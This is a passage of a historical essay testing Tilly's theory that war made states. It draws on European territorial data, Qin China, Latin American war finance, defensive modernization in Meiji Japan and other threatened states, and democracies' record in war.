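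Spruyt doubts that a shortage of cities had to lead to coercion, since a king could have allied with the peasants against the landowners. He also questions Tilly's comparison of early states to protection rackets, in which subjects paid whoever could protect them best. If protection were all that mattered, many more warlords should have become kings, but the same dynasties lasted for generations.

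### Whether war made states larger

In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson (2016) mapped every European state from 1100 to 1790. He counted a territory as a state if it had its own ruler, could collect taxes, and was not occupied by a foreign power. This definition includes hundreds of small principalities, free cities and church lands, many of them inside the Holy Roman Empire, that histories of the great powers tend to leave out.

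By Abramson's figures, the median area of a state fell from about 15,100 square kilometers in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly less than the area of modern Malta. Small states also survived better than large ones. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was roughly a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. The military revolution did not noticeably change this.

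Abramson's explanation is that wealth could buy military strength. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, while the French army at the end of the Hundred Years' War had an estimated 14,000 men. A rich city could hire a mercenary captain and his troops for a season without a large population of its own. This explanation is more convincing for the fifteenth century than for the eighteenth, when most great powers had professional standing armies.

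In *War Did Make States* (2023), Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues used Abramson's map and reached a conclusion much closer to Tilly's. They matched border changes between 1490 and 1790 to 346 interstate wars, and counted land as won in war if the state that gained it had just been fighting the state that lost it. Large states gained territory much faster in wartime than in peacetime, and states that had won land in earlier wars tended to win more in later ones. Cederman and colleagues measured the concentration of territory by summing the squares of the states' shares of Europe's area, which gives the probability that two places picked at random belong to the same state.

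| Measure | Earlier figure | 1790 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 263 (1490) | 215 |
| Average area, square kilometers | 33,000 (1400) | 71,000 |
| Median area, square kilometers | 15,100 (1100) | 290 |
| Concentration of territory | 0.09 (1490) | 0.23 |

These figures are compatible because a few states held most of the land. Suppose 200 small counties share a tenth of a continent's territory and five equal kingdoms share the rest. If one kingdom conquered two of the others, the number of states would fall only from 205 to 203. The typical state would still be a county, so Abramson's median would barely change, but the concentration index would rise from 0.16 to 0.36 because it mainly reflects the size of the kingdoms. Some of the fall in the median may also have come before 1490, when Tilly's process was supposed to begin.

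The two studies' findings on survival are also compatible. War by itself was only weakly associated with the disappearance of states, and Cederman and colleagues confirm that large states were more likely to disappear. But small states were in more danger during wars and large ones in peacetime, often because marriage or inheritance joined them to another state. Bavaria and the Palatinate, for instance, merged in 1777 because the Bavarian ruling line had died out.

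The history of individual powers is just as mixed. Prussia won most of its new territory in war, including the rich province of Silesia. France gained somewhat more land peacefully than through war after 1490. The Habsburgs were known for gaining land by marriage rather than war, and marriage does explain much of their early growth. But they later expanded southeast by taking land from the Ottomans, with whom they never intermarried.

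This evidence is much stronger for a link between war and expansion than for war causing the expansion. Large states started more wars, and whoever started a war usually gained from it, so ambition may have produced both the wars and the expansion. Cederman and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate cause from effect. When they compared each country only with its own past, earlier gains no longer clearly predicted later ones, although the pattern held in a similar test on pairs of states. However, they counted land that a weak state gave up under threat as a peaceful gain, which understates the role of force.

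### Inheritance, cities and the Church

Gorski and Sharma, in *Beyond the Tilly Thesis* (2017), attribute the fall in the number of states mainly to family law. Medieval rulers had often divided their lands among their sons. Where the eldest son came to inherit everything, a territory stayed in one piece, and marriage could join it to another. Abramson describes the German county of Nassau, which had no such rule and was split by two brothers in 1255. One of the halves broke into three in 1303, and conquest later reunited the three parts.

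Gorski and Sharma count twelve dynasties in 1300 and five in 1610. They see kings as heads of families, concerned more with their lineage than with territory for its own sake. In *Kinship, Property, and Authority*, Sharma calls the concentration of territory a direct consequence of dynastic succession and thinks that scholars have exaggerated the role of coercion.

Inheritance clearly explains many mergers, especially among large states in peacetime. This explanation overlaps with war, because many royal marriages were terms of a peace treaty and reflected who had won. Inheritance also gives little support to the idea that states centralized as they grew, because lands that joined by treaty usually kept much of their autonomy. A family could hold several crowns and still govern each kingdom through its own institutions.

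Trade could help or hinder a king. According to Spruyt, merchants wanted uniform weights and coins, written law, and relief from feudal dues, and a king could offer these over a wider area than a local lord. Towns therefore often supported kings against the nobility. Abramson emphasizes that where towns were rich and numerous, they could also keep kings out. In the band of cities from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, the number of states kept rising after it had begun to fall elsewhere.

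Abramson tested whether cities caused this fragmentation by using slow changes in climate that made some places better for growing wheat. Better harvests let more people live in towns, and no ruler could control the climate. He estimates that doubling the urban population of a 10,000-square-kilometer area added about 0.4 to 0.9 of a state. The method assumes that climate affected the number of states only through town growth. Good harvests could also have fed armies or enriched rural lords, although the result remained when he accounted for differences in income.

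In *Tilly Goes to Church*, Anna Grzymala-Busse traces the foundations of European states to the medieval Church and dates them to between 1000 and 1350, long before the wars that interested Tilly most. According to her argument, quoted at length in Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* (2021), the popes kept Europe divided by setting rulers against each other to stop anyone from rebuilding Charlemagne's empire. Kings fought the popes but copied the Church's courts, direct taxes, and chanceries (the offices that issued and kept official documents). Grzymala-Busse also points out that war could wreck states, as it exhausted France before the Revolution.

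If she is right, the tools of central government did not originate in war, though kings may still have used them more because of it. Dincecco (2023), in *New Perspectives on State Formation*, cites his finding with Cox and Onorato that medieval states under greater military pressure were more likely to set up parliaments. He also doubts that rivalry would have ended without the popes, since other rulers had reasons to keep Europe divided, and its mountains and forests made it hard to unite. The Church's policy might help explain why Europe had so many competitors, which Tilly mostly takes for granted.

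### Whether war centralized government

Central command was useful in battle. At its height the Swabian League, an alliance of south German towns, could raise more than 12,000 infantry. At Döffingen in 1388 it outnumbered the lords it was fighting but lost, partly because some forty commissioners from the member towns had to agree on each maneuver. The Hanseatic League, a similar alliance of trading towns, could not make all its members join a war against Denmark in 1360.

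The rise in taxes that Karaman and Pamuk measured is the best evidence that war also centralized government in peacetime. Dincecco also cites research on more than 2,300 towns in the German lands, where conflict was associated with greater fiscal capacity and more representative government. But Gennaioli and Voth point out that wars were already frequent before 1600, yet most states had failed to develop by then, so frequent fighting was evidently not enough to make states develop.

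Higher taxes also did not put the king's officials in charge of local life. Tilly himself thought that indirect rule prevailed until the French Revolution, even in France. Almost every state before then was *composite*, made up of territories that had joined at different times and kept much of their autonomy. The Habsburg and Russian empires gained the most territory of the four powers whose growth Cederman and colleagues traced, and both were slow to introduce direct rule. Their expansion is hard to reconcile with the idea that only centralized states could win.

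Conquest could substitute for centralization. During the Thirty Years' War, Sweden took so much from the German territories it occupied that it hardly had to raise taxes at home. Prussia later used the same strategy. A ruler could fund a war by taxing his own people, taking money from another ruler's people, or borrowing, and only taxing his own people required much new administration.

The timing of military competition also seems to have mattered. The political scientist Thomas Ertman argues that states drawn into it early often ended up with officials who treated their posts as private property, while states that came under pressure later could more easily build professional bureaucracies. Britain was an exception, which Ertman attributes to its parliament. Spruyt finds this close to circular, since Ertman does not explain why some parliaments were strong.

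### China's Warring States

Ancient China is the closest match to Tilly's theory. The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui compares China with Europe in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005). Between 656 and 221 BCE, many independent states fought, made alliances and absorbed each other, until one, Qin, conquered the last of its rivals. Europe never had a lasting conqueror of this kind, though Napoleon came close.

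Qin was not an obvious winner, since its neighbor Wei reformed first and took land from it. In the mid-fourth century BCE, Qin's chief minister Shang Yang, who had come from Wei, introduced more thorough reforms. The government registered households, conscripted and taxed peasants, gave rank to soldiers who succeeded in battle, and put appointed officials in charge of counties. Hui calls measures like these *self-strengthening reforms*. European rulers more often relied on what she calls *self-weakening expedients*, such as hiring mercenaries, borrowing, and selling public offices, which produced an army quickly but left the state weaker in the long run.

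Aristocrats who had lost privileges under Shang Yang brought about his death in 338 BCE, after the ruler who protected him had died, but Qin kept his system. This is a strong historical example of a compulsory arrangement, though the new ruler had his own reasons to keep a system that gave him so many soldiers and so much tax revenue.

Qin also introduced direct rule without gunpowder, about two thousand years before most of Europe did. If swords, crossbows and mass infantry were enough, gunpowder was not necessary for war to centralize a state, even if it helped in Europe.

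China provides only one such outcome, and Hui doesn't attribute it to administration alone. Qin also bribed its enemies' ministers, broke up their alliances and killed prisoners on a huge scale. Its rivals had reformed too, so Qin didn't win simply because it had centralized and they had refused to. The unified empire collapsed within fifteen years. The Han dynasty that followed kept much of Qin's administration, but at first it handed much of the east to semi-independent kings.

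China's neighbors Korea and Japan developed similar institutions between 400 and 800 CE. Cederman and colleagues cite work by Huang and Kang, which found that these states formed mainly through learning and emulation rather than war. A government can apparently copy another state's bureaucracy without facing anything like the military pressure that produced it.

### War and foreign loans in Latin America

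Latin America has long been the standard counterexample to Tilly's argument. Miguel Centeno, in *Blood and Debt* (2002), argued that the region's wars were too limited to build strong states, and that governments paid for them with foreign loans and customs duties, which let them fight without taxing incomes or confronting local elites.

Didac Queralt developed the point about loans in *Pawned States* (2022), which covers poorer countries around the world in the nineteenth century. He found that their wars were bigger, longer and more frequent than scholars usually suppose, but did not strengthen their governments because so much of the money came from abroad. Taxing citizens requires an administration and usually some bargaining over what they get in return. A foreign loan lets a ruler put off both. If the ruler later defaults, creditors may take over a source of revenue such as customs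 duties, which leaves the government weaker. The Dutch and English governments, by contrast, backed their war loans with reliable taxes.

Schenoni's *Bringing War Back In* (2024) disputes much of this. In an essay for the blog Broadstreet, he notes that nineteenth-century Latin America had almost twice as many interstate wars as Europe, and that they lasted twice as long on average. Governments in default or under naval blockade could hardly rely on foreign money. In his data, which run from independence to 1913, military disputes were associated with either no change or a fall in foreign loans and tariff revenue. They were also associated with falling currencies, which suggests that governments printed money, taxing their people through inflation. Coups and civil wars were twice as likely in the context of an international war.

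These results weaken Centeno's account of how wars were financed more than they support Tilly's account of how states grew. Many military disputes are minor incidents that need no loan, so an average across all disputes could hide heavy borrowing in the few large wars. Printing money also takes far fewer officials than collecting taxes. Schenoni himself accepts that measures like these may have been temporary.

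His main argument is that both sides strengthen the state in order to fight, but after the war, victory makes wartime politicians and taxes respectable, while defeat discredits them. He compared winners with losers and found that the two groups had been on similar paths before their wars, but that after a defeat the losers fell behind in railway mileage and revenue per head, and stayed behind for more than twenty years. Centeno had already acknowledged part of this pattern, writing that war enlarged government in Argentina and Brazil and practically eliminated the state in defeated Paraguay.

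Paraguay is a difficult case for the view that war rewards the better-organized state. By Schenoni's account, it had the most capable government in the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–1870) and mobilized the largest share of its people. It still lost to Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, which together were far larger. Paraguay survived but became poor and badly governed, and Argentina overtook it in the following decades. Schenoni concludes that chance plays a large part in deciding who wins, so a defeated state's institutions may have been good. But Paraguay lost so many people and so much land that these losses could explain much of its decline, even without any loss of faith in its government.

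### How strongly war selected among states

Almost no Latin American state disappeared in this period, so the removal of weak states cannot explain why some governments there became strong. Removal was also slow in early modern Europe, where the number of states fell by 48, or 18 percent, in three centuries. That is a net loss of about 0.07 percent a year, whereas after 1815 a little under 0.4 percent of states disappeared each year. New states offset some of the early modern losses, so the true rate of disappearance was higher, but many of those states disappeared through marriage and inheritance.

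Selection was much stronger when measured by territory. Concentration rose from 0.09, equivalent to 11 equal states sharing all of Europe's land, to 0.23, equivalent to just over 4. A few large powers therefore held a growing share of the land, even though most states were still tiny.

Adaptation was common among the larger states. Ten of the twelve that Karaman and Pamuk studied raised tax pressure, although nobles, towns and provinces still ran much of local government. There is no similar record for the two hundred or so smaller states. Their survival doesn't by itself show that decentralized states could survive, because a small state could still be centralized. A prince with 290 square kilometers could probably supervise most of his tax collectors, and Tilly observed that Europe's largest early states were often thinly controlled while some of the smaller ones were more tightly governed.

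The Habsburg monarchy is a better example of a state that survived without centralizing. It never managed to impose direct rule on all its lands, but it remained a great power until the First World War. In the 1780s Joseph II tried to govern his territories through a uniform administration, but resistance in Hungary and the Austrian Netherlands forced him to give up much of the plan. Cederman and colleagues think this failure eventually destroyed the monarchy, because nationalism made a loosely joined empire much harder to hold together. Nationalism later broke up other empires, and by the end of the twentieth century Europe's territory was less concentrated than in 1790.

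Most of the small German states disappeared soon after Abramson's data end. Between 1803 and 1806, under pressure from Napoleon, the larger princes took over nearly all the church lands and free cities, partly as compensation for territory they had lost to France. The German Confederation, founded in 1815, had about 39 members, and most of them had joined a united Germany by 1871. Duck of Minerva argues that the long survival of these states need not count against Tilly, because his theory doesn't specify how quickly they had to disappear. That is fair, but we can infer little about what any one generation had to do from a theory that allows a delay of three hundred years. A few small states outlasted the nineteenth century. Liechtenstein, a principality of 160 square kilometers, abolished its army in 1868 and is still independent.

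## Reform by states threatened with conquest

In 1868, a coalition of Japanese lords overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, and soon began to build a national army. Its leaders had watched Western navies force treaties on China and then Japan, and they feared Japan would become a colony. *Defensive modernization* is reform of a country's army, finances and institutions to avoid conquest by a stronger power. It is probably the clearest case of reluctant adoption, because many of the people involved had wanted to keep foreigners and their methods out altogether.

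### From buying guns to rebuilding the state

Reform usually began with a shock. Bentley's *Traditions and Encounters* gives four examples: the Ottomans lost Egypt, China lost the Opium War, Russia lost the Crimean War, and Japan had to accept an unequal treaty with the United States. A neighbor's defeat could also prompt change. Britain's defeat of China in 1842 alarmed the shogun's officials in Japan, who withdrew a standing order to fire on foreign ships. This was anticipatory adaptation, since no Western power had yet attacked Japan.

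Governments threatened with conquest bought weapons, which was the quickest response and upset the fewest people. But modern rifles need a supply of ammunition, so a government that doesn't want to depend on foreign sellers has to build arsenals and train engineers to run them. Soldiers who drill all year cannot also farm, so the government has to pay them, and it needs land surveys and tax officials to raise the money. Macmillan's *How did the Ottoman Empire and Egypt try to modernize themselves* describes how army reforms in both places "snowballed" into changes in education.

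Each of these steps deprived someone of money or standing. Old regiments lost their purpose, lords and tax farmers lost revenue, and peasants had to send their sons to the army. Reformers had to defeat these groups or buy them off. Where they couldn't, reform often stopped at the first step, and the state acquired new weapons without changing its system of government.

### Firearms in Japan before 1853

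Japan had already been through one rapid military change. In 1543, according to Japan's ministry of land and transport, Portuguese traders sheltering from a storm showed their matchlock muskets to the lord of the island of Tanegashima. He bought two and told a local swordsmith to copy them. Japan was fighting a long civil war, and within a few decades lords across the country were using guns. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, gunners made up about 30 percent of its forces.

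*Guns and Government* (Morillo 1995) uses Japan to test whether guns caused the changes in sixteenth-century European armies, because Japanese armies changed in much the same way. Some Japanese lords were surveying land for taxation and raising large infantry forces before guns arrived in 1543. This supports Black's argument that stronger governments came first in Europe.

The civil wars ended with the victory of Tokugawa Ieyasu, who became shogun in 1603 and destroyed his last major rivals in 1615. Apart from one large uprising in 1637–38, Japan then had more than two centuries of peace. The shoguns restricted gunmaking. They also required lords to spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, which kept the lords under supervision and used up money they might have spent on armies.

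In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese then went back to the sword and became almost entirely gun-free. If he was right, a society full of warriors chose to give up its most effective weapon. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, suggests that the story appealed to people who hoped for a world without nuclear weapons. Advocates on both sides of the American gun control debate have also used it.

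Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s, and the village records they cite are strong evidence against it. In major parts of the Kumamoto domain, peasants had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000, while warriors had 200. Peasants used their guns mainly to hunt and to keep boar and deer off the crops. Enomoto explains that the "sword hunt" of 1588 nominally covered guns too, but in practice it mostly restricted who could carry swords, to distinguish warriors from everyone else. After the uprising of 1637–38, the lord of one rebel area confiscated 324 guns, and his successor gave them back.

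The warriors did not give up guns either. Lauro (2012) found in *Displaying Authority* that they paraded guns in processions, set up marksmanship schools and kept guns in the shogun's arsenals. The historian Peter Lorge, quoted in lupusyonderboy's blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, calls Perrin's view "simply wrong".

Perrin's claims about production and technology are better supported. Lauro agrees that both declined, and attributes this to peace, the shogunate's restrictions and limited contact with other countries. Dutch traders brought flintlocks, which European armies were adopting, but Japanese gunners continued to use matchlocks. Japan therefore kept its guns but stopped improving them once the lords no longer fought each other and no foreign army threatened them, as the theory of competitive selection predicts. Japan is a poor example of a country safely refusing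 a weapon that its rivals had, because neglecting its guns was safe only while those rivals stayed away.

### The Meiji reforms

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought an American squadron into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open to foreign ships or risk war. The shogunate gave in, and over the next few years it signed treaties that opened ports, ended Japan's control of its import tariffs, and exempted foreigners from Japanese law.

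*Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) describes Japan at this time as a league of small states. The shogun directly ruled only about 15 percent of the country. Some 260 lords ruled the rest, with their own armies, taxes and laws, and there was no national treasury or army. The coastal domains responded separately to the foreign ships, casting cannon and buying firearms, which strained their finances. Two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Choshu, tried to resist the foreigners by force. Western warships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863 and Choshu's coast in 1864, and both domains then turned to buying Western arms.

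By then almost every faction wanted a united country. The shogunate had begun to build a modern navy and had approved the first railway. In 1866–67 it drew up plans to centralize power, which alarmed its rivals because a stronger shogunate might have shut them out of power for good. Satsuma, Choshu and two allied domains defeated it in 1868 and restored the emperor as the nominal ruler. They had fought under the slogan "revere the emperor and expel the barbarians", but once in power they gave up the aim of expelling foreigners.

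The new government moved quickly. In 1871 it turned the domains into prefectures under its own officials, and by 1873 it had introduced a national currency, a new land tax, public schools and conscription. It then converted the stipends of the samurai, the hereditary warriors, into government bonds and took away their right to wear swords. From 1876 the prefectures had to hand over their surplus revenue to the Ministry of Finance.

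Many Japanese hated these changes. Peasants revolted in 1873 and 1874 against the land tax, schools and conscription, and some believed that the new telegraph lines carried human blood to foreigners. The government executed ringleaders, but it also cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 percent of a plot's value and reduced compulsory schooling from a planned eight years to three. The largest revolt came in 1877, when samurai rose in Satsuma, the home of many of the new leaders. The conscript army beat them. Japan defeated China in 1894–95 and Russia ten years later.

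### Why China and Japan diverged

China was slower than Japan to reform its government, although it seemed to have a better start. It had an old central bureaucracy, no powerful hereditary lords outside the ruling dynasty's own elite, and a warning that came more than a decade earlier. Between 1861 and 1895 the Qing dynasty's "Self-Strengthening Movement" built arsenals, shipyards, military academies and telegraph lines. But it left most of the government and tax system alone, and conservative officials attacked reformers as traitors. In 1877 the authorities tore up China's first working railway, which was 14.5 kilometers long, amid local unrest. After losing to Japan in 1895 the court began to consider deeper reform, and after 1901 it announced changes much like Japan's, including provincial assemblies that helped to overthrow the dynasty in 1911–12.

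Koyama and colleagues attribute the difference between Japan and China to the countries' size and the directions from which enemies could attack. Another explanation is that Japan's leaders wanted development more, but a review of Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence* objects that officials elsewhere, such as Li Hongzhang in China, wanted it too.

Their model represents a country as a line with possible enemies at each end and a single government base. In their numerical example, Japan has a length of 2 and China 18, and each unit of length yields 10 in taxes. A government pays a fixed cost of 10, plus 0.1 times the square of the strength it builds. That strength falls by 8 for each unit of distance from the base, while a foreign threat weakens by 4 for each unit it moves inland. If a government leaves more than 0.4 units undefended at either end, its subjects will revolt.

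Suppose China faces a threat of 20 from the northern steppe alone. The government puts its base near that frontier, where a strength of 18.4 is enough. If an equal threat then appears at the other end, the base has to move to the middle, 8.6 units from each place where it must stop an enemy. The base now needs a strength of 18.4 + (8 × 8.6), or 87.2, and the cost rises from about 34 to 760. The table shows how much tax revenue is left in four situations.

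| Revenue left after defense | One government | Two governments, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, no threat | 10 | 0 |
| Japan, threat of 5 at each end | 3 | −2 |
| China, threat of 20 at one end | 136 | 126 |
| China, threat of 20 at both ends | −590 | 92 |

A small country threatened from both sides survives by pooling its resources under one government, while a large one does better by dividing its defense between two. The model also explains why reform was easier in Japan. To carry out reform, a government needs some control everywhere so that it can survey land and overcome local opposition. A central government that defends both ends of a small country already has this control. In a large divided country, both governments are strong near the frontiers and weak in the interior, so reform takes more effort and is worthwhile only if the expected gains are large. Officials who disagreed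 about the gains would have disagreed about reform, as they did in China.

Much of this fits the history. Until 1839 China's main enemies came from the north, and its capital and much of its administration were also in the north. Then Britain and France attacked from the sea while Russia pressed from Inner Asia, and in 1874 senior officials argued over which frontier to defend first. During the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, the court let provincial leaders raise their own armies and collect a new tax on trade.

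But the huge loss in the bottom row comes from assuming that one government can have only one base. If Beijing could have run two, it would have done at least as well as two separate governments. Some evidence suggests it couldn't. China had separate northern and southern fleets under different officials, and the southern one stayed out of most of the war with Japan. The court also undermined provincial leaders who grew too powerful. This suggests that distrust was as much of a problem as distance. The example also assumes taxes and costs that leave each half of a divided Japan with nothing to spare even in peacetime, so any serious threat is bound to ruin it.

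Koyama and colleagues cite the fall of the Ottoman Empire as a parallel to China's. Like China, the empire was large and had enemies on several sides, but its government responded by centralizing. From the 1820s it took back power from provincial notables, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

### Four other threatened states

| State | Main threat | What the government copied | Who resisted | Outcome |
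|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qing China | Britain from 1839, Russia from the 1850s, later Japan | Arsenals and warships; after 1901, schools and assemblies | Conservative officials, local gentry | Lost territory; dynasty fell in 1912 |
| Ottoman Empire | Russia and Austria, from the late 18th century | Drilled infantry, schools, law codes, a constitution | Janissaries, provincial notables | Lost most of its territory; ended in 1922 |
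| Egypt | France in 1798, then the Ottoman sultan | Conscript army, factories, schools | Mamluks, peasants | European powers limited its army in 1841; Britain occupied it in 1882 |
| Siam | Britain from the 1820s, France from the 1860s | Salaried officials, standing army, schools | Nobles, provincial rulers | Lost territory but stayed independent |
| Ethiopia | Britain in 1868, Egypt in the 1870s, Italy from 1885 | Rifles and artillery; later, ministries and a constitution | Regional lords, clergy | Beat Italy in 1896; Italy occupied it from 1936 to 1941 |

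In the Ottoman Empire, the old army was the main obstacle to reform. Sultan Selim III created a European-style infantry in the 1790s, and the Janissaries, the empire's traditional infantry corps, led the revolt that deposed him in 1807. The next year, provincial notables agreed to help the army in return for recognition of their wealth and power. According to Yildiz's *Ottoman Military Organization 1800 1918*, the old leadership in Istanbul plotted against these newcomers, and the civil war that followed delayed reform by about twenty years. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, turning artillery on their barracks.

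By then the sultan had needed troops from Muhammad Ali, his governor in Egypt, to fight a rebellion in Greece. Muhammad Ali had massacred the Mamluks, Egypt's old military elite, and conscripted peasants, some of whom blinded or maimed themselves to avoid service. He paid for the army partly through state monopolies on crops such as cotton. His forces beat the sultan's in 1832 and 1839. The reforms had worked so well that Britain and other European powers stepped in to stop them. They made him give up Syria, limited his army to 18,000 men, and held Egypt to a trade treaty that banned his monopolies.

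Siam's kings signed an unequal trade treaty with Britain in 1855, after watching Britain defeat Burma and China. From the 1890s King Chulalongkorn replaced hereditary provincial rulers with salaried officials. Ethiopia changed much less. Emperor Menelik II bought large numbers of modern rifles, some of them from Italy, but his army still consisted largely of regional lords and their followers. At Adwa in 1896, around 100,000 Ethiopians routed an Italian force less than a fifth as large.

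### Which states stayed independent

If reform was compulsory, states that reformed should have survived much more often than states that didn't, but the record is mixed. Japan and Siam reformed and kept their independence. Burma's King Mindon also built factories and paid officials salaries, but Britain annexed what was left of his kingdom in 1885. Hawaii had a written constitution from 1840 and treaties with the great powers, but the United States annexed it in 1898. Vietnam's court rejected most proposals for reform and lost the country to France. Persia reformed little and remained formally independent, largely because Britain and Russia each wanted to keep the other out.

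These cases don't show that reform was useless, because governments tended to reform when they were in the most danger. Reformers would therefore have been conquered often even if reform helped. A state's size also mattered. Koyama and colleagues point out that very small states in their model collapse whatever they do, and suggest that this is why Korea, Vietnam and Sulu (a sultanate in the southern Philippines) lost their independence. Even so, reform did not guarantee survival, and a state could sometimes survive without it.

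Historians disagree about why Siam stayed independent. Charney (2024), in *Military Reform in Siam*, argues that a strong military, able to take over the government, was decisive. He contrasts Siam with Ethiopia and Hawaii, where traditional courts undermined the army's autonomy. His argument is hard to reconcile with the crisis of 1893, when French gunboats forced their way past Siam's forts to Bangkok and Siam had to give up its claim to most of Laos. Three years later, Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of the central river valley, which suited both as a buffer between their colonies. Fazal found that buffer states were usually in more danger than other states, but Siam's two neighbors managed to make a deal. Siam's new administration probably helped, because it could keep order and honor treaties. Chenpitayaton (2014), in *Culture and Defensive Modernization in Thailand,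 1855-1932*, warns against both the national success story and the view of Siam as a mere periphery of the world economy.

Ethiopia's victory is good evidence that a country could adopt the weapons without centralizing, at least for a while. Forty years later Italy returned with aircraft, poison gas and several hundred thousand men, and Ethiopia lost. Even a more centralized Ethiopia probably could not have bought or built enough weapons to stop the invasion.

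Japan's successful reforms also made its neighbors less safe. Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895. In 1910 it annexed Korea, which had closed itself to the West for as long as it could and had begun reforming later than Japan.

### Foreign threats and domestic rivals

Reformers had domestic as well as foreign enemies, and they could use warnings about foreigners against both. Muhammad Ali built his army largely to make himself independent of the sultan. Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, who had deposed earlier sultans. Yildiz asks whether this was a military reform or a coup d'état, and it was probably both. The Janissaries were ineffective against Russia and dangerous to the sultan, so Mahmud would have had good reason to get rid of them even in peacetime.

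Satsuma and Choshu used the foreign threat in the same way when they accused the shogun of weakness. But the shogunate was also planning to centralize, so the ambition of the civil war's winners can't fully explain the reforms. Koyama and colleagues find that Japan's leaders shared a fear of colonization and disagreed mostly about the speed and method of reform.

The Meiji reforms also hurt many of the people whose support the government most needed. Lords gave up their domains, and the government abolished the privileges of the samurai, though it was itself made up of samurai. Such reforms are better evidence of compulsion than reforms that hurt only the reformers' enemies. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the leading reformers were mostly samurai of middle or low rank who gained high office. The lords also did fairly well, since the government took over their debts and gave them generous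 incomes.

### Which institutions to copy

Reformers under foreign pressure still had considerable choice about how to govern. Japan's leaders sent a large mission to America and Europe in 1871. They modeled the navy on Britain's, and the army first on France's and then, after Prussia beat France, on Germany's. Some court nobles wanted an absolute monarchy, but the officials who favored a constitutional one prevailed. The constitution of 1889 drew heavily on Prussia's. It left the emperor with command of the armed forces but created an elected lower house whose consent the government needed for new taxes.

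Siam built a central bureaucracy without a parliament and remained an absolute monarchy until 1932. The Ottomans adopted a constitution in 1876, but the sultan suspended it two years later, and it returned only after army officers revolted in 1908. The historian Virginia Aksan, writing on globalautonomy.ca, argues that defensive reform under European pressure held back the empire's constitutional government and economic independence. If so, the threat of conquest strengthened the sultan's officials more than it limited them.

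Many reformers nevertheless thought that constitutions made countries strong. When Japan defeated Russia in 1905, people across Asia saw it as a victory for a constitutional state over an autocracy. The next year, Persians won a parliament and the Qing court announced plans for a constitution. Reformers may have misread the war, since Japan's generals answered to the emperor, not to parliament. Even so, they did not always see central control as the source of their rivals' power.

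Some of this borrowing was also meant to satisfy foreign governments, which refused to give up their citizens' exemption from Japanese law until Japan had courts and legal codes they recognized. Japan ended the exemption in 1899 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Ethiopia adopted its first constitution, which borrowed heavily from Japan's, in 1931, four years before Italy invaded.

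## How democracies and decentralized systems fare in competition

The Asian reformers who admired Japan's victory in 1905 thought that a constitution had made Japan stronger. If they were right, concentrating power does not always help a state compete. Some new weapons have made rulers depend more on ordinary people, and over the past two centuries democracies have won most of their wars.

### Weapons that armed ordinary people

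The historian William McNeill gives an early example in *The Pursuit of Power* (1982). Chariot armies needed teams of trained horses and bronze, which required scarce tin, so a small elite did the decisive fighting. Iron ore is much more common than tin. Once smiths learned to make good weapons from iron, after about 1200 BCE, farmers and herders could afford to arm themselves. McNeill argues that they overthrew ruling groups whose power had rested on chariots.

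Cheap weapons did not keep power dispersed for long, because rulers could buy them too. The same technology could weaken one elite and, a few centuries later, help a central government. Assyria used iron to equip large armies and ruled its conquests through appointed governors. In the Seshat data, iron weapons and cavalry were among the best predictors of larger and more complex states.

In the nineteenth century, rulers came to need many more ordinary people. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). They found that railways led to much larger armies because they could move and supply far more men, and that precision weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth century. They found little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in how many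 men states mobilized, which is a reason not to put too much weight on nationalism as an explanation for larger armies.

A ruler who needs millions of willing soldiers has to offer them something in return. Alesina, Reich and Riboni, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argue that when states replaced mercenaries with conscripts, elites took less for themselves, provided more public services and encouraged a common national identity. Some rulers also extended the vote, and Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, reviews research showing that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. One explanation is that soldiers had little reason to trust a government's promise of better treatment after the war unless they could vote it out for breaking that promise.

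Swedish campaigners linked military service to voting rights with the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and gave nearly all men the vote in 1909. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to servicemen from the age of 19. But Japan had conscripts from 1873 and did not let all adult men vote until 1925. Russia introduced universal service in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906. Mass armies seem to have improved ordinary people's bargaining position without determining which rights they won. These armies also required censuses, draft offices and higher taxes, so a country could become more democratic and more centrally administered at the same time.

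### The record of democracies at war

The political scientist David Lake found in *Powerful Pacifists* (1992) that democracies had won about 80 percent of their wars since 1816, and autocracies 43 percent. This contradicted Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought democracies were bad at foreign policy, and the many Western leaders who feared as late as the Cold War that dictatorships had an advantage in war. Lake argued that autocrats take more from their subjects than they give back, which stunts the economy, while democracies have more to spend on defense and tend to fight in large coalitions.

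In *Democracies at War*, Reiter and Stam (2002) separated states that started wars from those on the side that was attacked. They used 197 cases, each covering one country in one war or phase of a war, and left out draws.

| Share of wars won | Started the war | On the side attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 93% (14 of 15) | 63% (12 of 19) |
| Mixed regimes | 58% (21 of 36) | 40% (18 of 45) |
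| Dictatorships | 60% (21 of 35) | 34% (16 of 47) |

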